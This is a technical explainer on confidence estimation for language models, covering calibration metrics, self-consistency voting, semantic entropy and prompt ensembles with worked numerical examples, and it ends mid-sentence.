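# Uncertainty estimates for language models from repeated reasoning, varied prompts and stated confidence

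## What a confidence estimate is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their replies tend to be fluent whether or not they are right, so the wording alone is a poor guide to reliability. A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that a given answer is correct. Researchers have proposed many ways to produce this number without looking up the correct answer. Comparing these methods requires knowing roughly how a model produces text and having a way to score the estimates.

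### Tokens, sampling and reasoning chains

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. The simplest procedure, called greedy decoding in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), always picks the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Two sampled replies to the same question can therefore differ, and one unlikely word early on may change the rest of the reply.

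A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As t approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Changing the temperature changes how often sampled answers agree, and so affects any estimate based on agreement, even though what the model has learned stays the same. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) followed the model developers' recommendations and ran one model at 1.0 and two others at 0.6, so 80% agreement at one temperature need not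 mean the same as 80% at the other.

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain first. Chains can be very long, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

### Why the probability of the text is a poor guide

Since the model computes probabilities anyway, the obvious candidate for a confidence estimate is the probability of the answer it wrote. For an answer of T tokens this is a product:

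p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × … × p(token T, given all earlier tokens)

The first problem is that the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The string "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, but its meaning has a probability of 0.9. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and avoids it by labelling the options with letters so that a single token stands for each answer. This works well, but only for multiple-choice questions.

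The other problem is length, because each additional token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token in a 1,000-token reply has probability 0.99, the whole reply has a probability of about 1 in 23,000, even if its content is correct. Taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, cancels the effect of length and in this case gives back 0.99. Kuhn and colleagues object that doing so assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. Kadavath and colleagues note, for instance, that harder programming questions naturally need longer answers.

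A reasoning chain makes both problems worse, because the probability of the full text is then the probability of only one way of reaching the answer. A better measure is the total probability of all the chains that end in that answer. There are too many chains to list, but we can estimate the total by sampling some and counting the fraction that end in that answer.

Even a perfect count would only give the probability that the model *produces* an answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is *true*. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) explicitly assumes that the two probabilities are equal and notes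 that work on sampling usually leaves this assumption unstated. The assumption is sometimes a good one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and found that the share of the most common meaning matched accuracy well in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The match broke down after instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, and also when the model wrote a reasoning chain, both of which are standard in the models people now use.

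### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence estimate has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

Calibration and correct ranking can each occur without the other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes assigning a score of 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse case, in which a wrong answer scores 0.90 and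 a right one scores 0.99. The scores rank the two answers correctly, but anyone who took the 0.90 at face value would be badly misled.

Calibration is usually the easier of the two to repair. With enough questions whose answers are known, one can learn, for example, that answers the model gives 90% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and relabel them as 70%. Relabelling cannot separate right from wrong answers that share the same score. It also works only for questions like those used to work out the new labels, because calibration depends on the questions as well as the estimate. Matta and colleagues point out that an estimate with no calibration error on a whole benchmark can be far off on a single topic or difficulty level within it.

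### Three scores and a worked example

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and the other ten at 60%, of which six are right. Overall, it gets 13 of the 20 right.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

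ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here the gaps are 0.2 and 0, each with weight one half, so the ECE is 0.10. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If eight of the 60% answers had been right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but one wide bin would give 0 because the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel. Papers use different bins and formulas, so their figures are not directly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width. Matta and colleagues use twenty bins and take the square root of the average squared gap.

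**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − c)²

The 90% answers contribute 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5, and the 60% answers 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. The total, 4.9, divided by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.245, where lower is better. In a decomposition given by Lamb and colleagues, the score equals the calibration error, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus a term for how well the estimates separate easy cases from hard ones. In the example that is 0.02 + 0.2275 − 0.0025. The variance term depends on the model's accuracy, so comparing models by their Brier scores can be misleading. Kadavath and colleagues warn that a weak model, wrong nearly every time, can get an excellent Brier score by putting a probability near 0 on all its answers.

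**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Thirteen right and seven wrong answers make 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 28 of them (7 × 4), and 45 are ties (7 × 3 + 6 × 4). Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.555, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

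Other confidence values for the same twenty answers show how the scores diverge. The ECE column uses one bin for each distinct confidence value.

| Confidence on the same 20 answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on ten, 0.60 on ten (the example) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| The same groups relabelled 0.70 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 on everything | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 on the 13 right, 0.90 on the 7 wrong | 0.32 | 0.284 | 1 |

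The last row ranks the answers perfectly but has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four. The third row assigns 65% to every answer, so it contains no information about any single one, yet it beats the original estimate on both scores. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares this constant 65% with an equally accurate predictor that always reports 99%. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.34, while every measure based on ranking stays the same.

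How high an AUROC needs to be depends on the application. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. The share of correct answers withheld was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

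When a paper claims "calibration" but reports only AUROC, its evidence concerns ranking, and the stated percentages may still be far off. Lamb and colleagues criticize earlier work on uncertainty over meanings for testing discrimination and mostly leaving calibration unmeasured. AUROC can still be a sound choice. Del and colleagues explain that they chose it because models often misjudge the scale when they state a confidence, and because agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. (They report AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, so their 73.8 is 0.738 here.) In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked developers' public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

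### Ensembles and the three families

Before large language models existed, machine learning researchers estimated uncertainty by training several predictors, pooling their outputs, and treating disagreement as a sign of doubt. Such a group of predictors is called an ensemble. In bagging, an older variety common with decision trees, each member learns from its own random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, applied the idea to neural networks. They started each network from different random weights, trained all of them on the full data, and averaged the predicted probabilities. If three of five networks give a diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.58, and the disagreement is a further sign that the prediction is uncertain. A survey by Gillis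 and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still ranks these deep ensembles as the gold standard.

The method depends on the members being different. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that members that converge on similar solutions show little spread even when their shared prediction is wrong. This matters for language models because the pooled predictions usually come from querying one model repeatedly, with the same gaps in its knowledge each time. Training several large models is often prohibitively expensive, as Kuhn and colleagues observe.

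Three families of methods work within that limit. Self-consistency, usually credited to Wang and colleagues (2022), samples several reasoning chains for one question, takes the most common final answer, and uses that answer's share of the votes as the confidence estimate. Prompt ensembles, usually credited to Jiang and colleagues (2023), present the same question in differently worded or ordered prompts and pool the results. The third family prompts the model to assess its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues, usually cited for this approach, use the probability that the model assigns to the label "True", which they call P(True). In verbalised confidence, a closely related method, the model writes its confidence as text, such as "85%".

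These methods differ in the access they need. P(True) requires the model's internal token probabilities. Vote counting and verbalised confidence are black-box methods, which need only the model's text output, and Xiong and colleagues stress that many commercial models return nothing else. In one of their comparisons, on models from 2023 or earlier, internal access raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.605, and both figures are fairly close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

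### What the number is for

A system with a confidence estimate can abstain or pass the question to a person or a stronger model when its confidence is low, and it can tell the user how far to trust the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe confidence as the signal for whether a software agent, which takes actions as well as writing text, should act, ask the user or stop. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* scores such triage directly, by the share of cases the system handles on its own, its accuracy on those cases, and the share of would-be errors that reach a human reviewer.

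Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. An operator who can set a cut-off from past cases with known answers mainly needs good ranking. A user who sees only "90%" on a screen needs that number to be accurate, and so does an automatic rule that weighs costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs five times as much as a human check. The rule should then send an answer for checking whenever confidence is below 80%. The ten answers at 90% in the worked example would all skip the check, but three of them are wrong, so skipping would cost 1.5 times as much as checking all ten.

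## Sampling several reasoning chains and counting agreement

Self-consistency began as a way to improve accuracy, but it also provides a confidence estimate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as an alternative to greedy decoding, which commits a model to a single reasoning chain and any mistakes in it. The method assumes that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty routes tend to lead to different answers. If so, the answer that most chains reach is probably right, and a larger majority suggests a higher probability that it is right.

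### From samples to a vote share

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Write a prompt containing a few solved examples that show their intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues used eight handwritten examples for arithmetic and four to seven for commonsense questions.
2. Sample m replies to the question at a temperature above 0.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply. In the 2022 experiments a small program looked for the text after "The answer is".
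4. Return the most common answer.
5. Divide its votes by m. This is the vote share, which serves as the confidence estimate.

In symbols, if aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, then

vote share of answer a = (1/m) × Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles because the chain left out the last 15. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both stretches from 60 and the other by placing the later stop at mile 45. If 28 of 40 chains ended in 25, the method would return 25 with a confidence of 0.7.

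The vote share estimates the total probability of all the chains that end in a:

P(a | question) = Σ P(r, a | question), summed over every possible chain r

The count covers only final answers, so a high vote share doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. When one model was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, it reached the correct "no" in two sampled chains, but the population figures in its reasoning were slightly off. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

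### What the 2022 experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested UL2, LaMDA, two versions of GPT-3, and PaLM, without any further training. PaLM was the largest, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They sampled 40 chains per question and averaged the results over 10 runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with voting. LaMDA's rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2's from 4.1% to 7.3%. All these models are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest. Most of the gain came from the first 5 or 10 chains. On LaMDA, voting over sampled chains was more accurate than voting over reworded or reordered prompts.

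Voting made little or no difference on tasks the model could not do. UL2 scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting. On a yes-or-no task about coin flips, voting raised its score from 50.4% to 50.5%.

There is much less evidence about uncertainty than about accuracy. It consists of one plot, for GSM8K, of accuracy against the percentage of chains that agree with the final answer. Wang and colleagues found the two "highly correlated" and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. This correlation is evidence of ranking, not of calibration. They give no calibration error for the vote share, although their conclusion lists "improved calibration" among the method's benefits. In a footnote, they call the model "not well calibrated", but they are referring to the probabilities it assigns to its own chains. Their reason is that these probabilities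 hardly differ between correct and incorrect solutions, which is a failure of discrimination in the terms used here.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard for the models of the time. They asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical answers, and plotted the frequency of the most common answer against its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal, as calibration requires, even though the model got only 42.7% of the questions right. The smaller o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were less well calibrated than their larger counterparts. The paper plots these results but gives no figure for the calibration error, so the match for o1-preview can't be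 stated more precisely.

### Why weighting the votes changes little

Plain voting counts every chain equally, although the model considers some chains more probable than others. Using those probabilities as weights looks like an obvious improvement. Wang and colleagues tried it with PaLM on GSM8K and got these accuracies:

| How the chains count | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 74.4 |
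| Weighted by length-normalised probability, summed | 74.1 |
| Weighted by raw probability, summed | 59.9 |
| Weighted by length-normalised probability, averaged per answer | 22.1 |

Length normalisation, the T-th root described earlier, gave nearly the same weight to every chain, so the result was close to plain voting. For example, two chains of 100 tokens with typical token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 have normalised weights of 0.95 and 0.93, so the first counts for only 2% more than the second. Their raw probabilities are about 0.0059 and 0.0007, a ratio of more than eight to one. Raw weights therefore let a few chains decide the outcome, and accuracy falls back towards the 56.5% of greedy decoding. They also count probability twice, since sampling already draws probable chains more often. Averaging is worst because it ignores how many chains reached each answer, so an answer reached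 once can beat an answer reached thirty times if its single chain is slightly more probable.

Adding up the raw probability of each distinct chain once avoids the double counting. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, combined this with a filter that discards improbable chains. On four mathematics benchmarks, they matched the accuracy of self-consistency with at most half as many samples. They also proved that the sampling error can shrink exponentially, but the rate depends on how many different chains lead to the answer. If an answer's probability of 0.7 is spread evenly over 10,000 chains, 40 samples capture less than 0.3% of it.

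More recent evidence favours the plain count. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared weighted with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and found that weighting beat the plain majority in none of them after statistical correction. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The weights can even favour wrong answers, since with the same underlying model, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer when the reasoning mode was off but an error when it was on.

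### Sampling error

A vote share from a handful of chains is only an estimate of p, the probability that the model produces that answer. Zhou and colleagues split its expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = p(1 − p)/m + (p − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Drawing more chains reduces the sampling error, p(1 − p)/m, but doesn't change the other term, (p − c)², because that term reflects the model itself.

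The square root of the sampling term is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and p. For p = 0.7, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.14, with 10 chains and about 0.07 with 40, so halving the error takes four times as many chains. Under any rule with a cut-off, this error can change whether an answer passes. If a system accepts answers with a vote share of at least 0.8, an answer with p = 0.7 should fail, but it passes by chance 38% of the time with 10 chains and 11% of the time with 40.

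The winning answer's vote share also tends to overestimate how often the model would give that answer, because the formula applies to an answer fixed in advance, whereas self-consistency picks the winner after counting the votes. This bias accounts for some of the overconfidence in small samples. If a model is evenly split between two options, the winning share is always 1 with a single chain and averages 0.75 with 3 chains, 0.62 with 10 and 0.56 with 40.

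The benefit of extra samples shrinks quickly. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) found that 3 to 5 samples were enough to improve the Brier score noticeably, and that the gains levelled off after 15 to 20. Stopping early saves money. At late 2023 and early 2024 prices, sampling GPT-4 forty times under each of five prompts cost them between $0.61 and $0.99 per question.

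### Two models with the same accuracy

Even with unlimited chains, a vote share may be far above or below the accuracy. Two hypothetical models, both right in 60% of single samples, illustrate this.

If a noisy model answers two-option questions and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 40 samples is right about 90% of the time, counting a tie as half. The average winning share is about 0.61, so the vote share understates the majority's accuracy by almost 0.3. Even with a 24 to 16 split, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 26 to 1.

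The fixed model always gives the right answer on 60% of the questions, and on each of the others it always gives the same wrong answer. Its vote share is 1 on every question and its accuracy is 0.6, however many chains are sampled. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have identical scores.

Recalibrating agreement scores on questions with known answers would correct the noisy model's estimates, so 24 votes out of 40 would become 96% confidence. For the fixed model, it could only lower every score from 100% to 60%. An operator cannot tell which case applies from single-sample accuracy alone.

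*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines a margin as the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one. As chains are added, the chance that the vote goes wrong shrinks exponentially if the margin is positive, but the vote settles on the wrong answer just as reliably if it is negative. The paper tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with nine chains per problem. For each model, on 6.6% of the problems, at least one chain reached the right answer but a more common wrong answer outvoted it. Errors that all the chains share are even harder to detect because the chains show no disagreement.

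### Other ways of reading the same votes

The vote share looks only at the winner. Ten chains that split 6–4 and ten that split 6–2–1–1 both give 0.6, although only the 6–4 split has a serious rival. Lyu and colleagues compared the vote share, which they call agreement, with two measures that use more of the distribution:

gap = share of the top answer − share of the runner-up

entropy score = 1 − H / log k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

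Here pᵢ is the share of chains that give answer i, and k is the number of distinct answers. H is the entropy, which is 0 when all chains agree and largest when the votes spread evenly. The 6–2–1–1 split has a gap of 0.4 and an entropy score of 0.21. The 6–4 split has a gap of 0.2 and an entropy score of 0.03.

They tested eight models on nine datasets covering math problems, multi-step questions, robot planning and family relationships. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 under each of five prompt styles. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for six of the models, alongside the best competing method tested on each.

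| Model | Vote share | Gap | Entropy score | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 (P(True)) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 (verbalised) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 (verbalised) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 (text probability) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 (text probability) |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384 (text probability) |

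On average, counting agreement among samples beat the other methods tested with every model, but only the Codex comparison included all the alternative methods. The comparison for the open models included only text probability, and the one for the two GPT chat models included only verbalised confidence.

The choice among the three measures matters less. The plain vote share did best for Codex and most of the open models, while the gap and the entropy score were slightly ahead for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training with human feedback explains this, but they had no matched pair of models to test it. One possible mechanism is that the gap equals the vote share when all chains agree and is lower otherwise, so it helps when vote shares are too high and hurts when they are too low.

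Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap as a default. The entropy score can rise even when the model has become no more certain, which counts against it. Forty chains that split 20–20 score 0. If one of them switches to a third answer, making the split 20–19–1, the score jumps to 0.28 because k, the number of distinct answers, has gone from 2 to 3.

The averages also hide poor results on some datasets. On CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related, GPT-4's vote share had a Brier score of 0.443, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 0.5 to every answer. On MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems, the same method scored 0.010. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, asking GPT-4 to describe its confidence in words did slightly better than counting votes (0.195 against 0.205).

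Larger models had better Brier scores. In the LLaMA family, the score fell from 0.232 at 7 billion parameters to 0.154 at 70 billion. Calibration improved too, with the ECE falling from 0.179 to 0.118, though much of the improvement in Brier score could reflect higher accuracy, which the score also rewards. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in the one pair compared, raising the ECE of Mistral-7B from 0.144 to 0.174.

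### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Counting votes breaks down when the answers are sentences, since two chains can agree without sharing a single phrase. Wang and colleagues noted that their method could extend to open text given a good test of whether two answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues supplied such a test in 2023. Two answers mean the same thing if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and compares each with one member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the implication runs both ways, and otherwise starts a new one. The uncertainty is the entropy over the groups:

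semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the city.

A small language model trained to recognise implication did the comparisons, and it was right on 92.7% to 95.5% of a hand-labelled sample. With ten answers per question from OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On the trivia set, OPT produced an average of 3.89 different meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower settings gave too little variety to indicate uncertainty and higher ones made the answers worse.

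In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the raw strings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. They also introduced a discrete version that replaces the probabilities with each group's share of the samples. It performed about as well and can be used with black-box models.

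Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right one in one sample and a wrong one in the next. A model repeats a misconception learned from its training data in every sample, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect such errors.

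The grouping step also introduces errors. For a question about when a television service launched, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put these compatible answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

Long passages need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers, averaged over the questions. This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

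Semantic entropy is a ranking score, not a probability. With ten samples it ranges from 0 to about 2.3, so its calibration can't be assessed until it is converted to a probability. Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROC instead of the Brier score, arguing that the Brier score would require the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer. Sampling can estimate that total as the share of samples in the chosen answer's group. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes an error measure called Sem-ECE, which uses this share as the confidence and computes the ECE as usual.

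### When sampled answers should be calibrated

None of this explains why a vote share should match accuracy. Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for making its samples disagree at the right rate. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when the share of samples with the most common meaning should match how often that meaning is correct, a property they call semantic calibration.

A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model's top answer takes 70% of the samples on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from the top answer on those questions would lower the loss. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvements left, so it should already be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the core of this argument, that a model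 is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment based on the top answer's share can reduce its loss.

The improvement also has to be easy to learn, and that depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it must adjust its first token. To do that, it needs some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes any of them. This is plausible for the capital of France but much less so for a long calculation, where the model reaches the answer only by working through the steps. The argument also assumes that training finds all the easy improvements, and the proof that these adjustments are easy covers only a simplified case.

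Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory's predictions in more than 650 experiments on four datasets, two of math problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1.

Base models that answer directly were calibrated in nearly every experiment. Size made no difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model's vote shares can therefore match its accuracy, provided its samples disagree as often as they should.

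Post-training often made calibration worse, usually by making models overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies, with the same cross-entropy loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version further trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, with a different objective, was significantly worse. *BaseCal* (2026) also found that post-trained models were worse calibrated than their base versions in three model families.

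Rewarding correct answers could have this effect because a model earns the most reward by always giving the likelier answer. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being correct and answer B a 30% chance. A model that samples A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always says A is right with probability 0.7. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards always saying A, like the fixed model described above. A's vote share climbs to 1, but its chance of being correct stays at 0.7.

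Reasoning chains worsened calibration on the math problems even in base models, this time by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples, much as with the noisy model. Post-trained models using chains were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder, competition-level problems. A correction learned on GSM8K would therefore have worsened the estimates on the harder problems.

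To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five base models of different sizes. Each add-on had to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Vote shares were well calibrated when this prediction was easy but not when it was hard, which was mainly when the models used reasoning chains. The test doesn't require correct answers, so in principle it can flag unreliable vote shares on questions that have no answer key.

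The finding about chains seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who report that explanations improve calibration in almost every model. Sampling temperature may explain much of the difference, though neither paper tests this. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4, which concentrates the votes on fewer answers. That would make well-calibrated direct answers overconfident and underconfident chains better calibrated. If so, whether reasoning helps or harms calibration depends partly on the temperature the operator chooses.

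The theory also gives no reason to expect the o1-preview result on SimpleQA, since that model had extensive post-training and writes long chains. The result doesn't refute the theory, which does not rule out calibration in such models. But before treating their vote shares as probabilities of being correct, users have to compare them with accuracy on questions with known answers, at the temperature and number of samples they will use later.

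Even for base models, the guarantee covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, as a likely exception. If most of what people have written on a subject repeats a myth, a model that reproduces the text faithfully will repeat the myth in most of its sampled answers.

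## Asking the same question through several prompts

Self-consistency samples many replies to one prompt, so a phrasing that pushes the model towards a wrong answer affects every sample. A prompt ensemble also varies the phrasing and pools the results.

### How much the wording matters

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 prompts containing a few solved examples. Its accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best published results, depending on the format, the choice of examples and even their order. They traced this variation to a bias towards certain answers, such as those that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in the training text.

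The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the wording. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Zhengbao Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a short story about Addison, who practises for months before taking a driving test. Asked to describe Addison, a model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When "dedicated" replaced "devoted", the probability rose to 0.94. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that smaller changes, such as switching capitals to lower case or altering the spaces between parts of a prompt, can change the replies dramatically.

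### CAPE and an earlier paper with a similar citation

The usual citation for prompt ensembles is *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, a 2023 workshop paper by Mingjian Jiang, Ruan and colleagues. Their method, CAPE, replaces the separately trained networks of a deep ensemble with one model and several prompts. CAPE creates the prompts by, for example, paraphrasing the template (the fixed text around the question) or reordering the answer options. It needs no further training, and the prompts can run together as a batch. The abstract reports significant calibration improvements for instruction-tuned models but gives no figures.

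The 2020 paper by Zhengbao Jiang's group is easy to confuse with CAPE, but it studied older models and varied a different part of the text. It tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 matched their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and found that they did not. The ECEs were 0.231, 0.225 and 0.244, with accuracies of only 27% to 31%. (These ECEs cover every candidate answer, not just the one the model chose, so they are not comparable with most later figures.)

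One remedy they tried was paraphrasing the candidate answers but not the question. They translated each answer into German and back, kept the five most frequent versions, and added up their probabilities. Adding makes sense because the versions are alternative continuations of the same prompt, like "Paris" and "It's Paris". On a question-answering version of T5 that they had already tuned for better calibration, paraphrasing lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051, and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder set of questions. It made no difference when the model had to extract its answer from a passage. Rescaling the probabilities with a single learned number reduced the ECE more in all three cases.

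### What averaging does to confidence

Different prompts each produce a complete set of probabilities, so these have to be averaged rather than added. With n prompts, the pooled probability of answer a is

P(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a | prompt i)

Suppose one prompt gives options A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging across the prompts gives 0.65 and 0.35, so the ensemble answers A with a confidence of 0.65. Used separately, the prompts would give answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75.

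Pooling can never push the top probability above that average. Whichever answer wins overall, its probability under each prompt is at most the highest probability under that prompt. Averaging over the prompts gives

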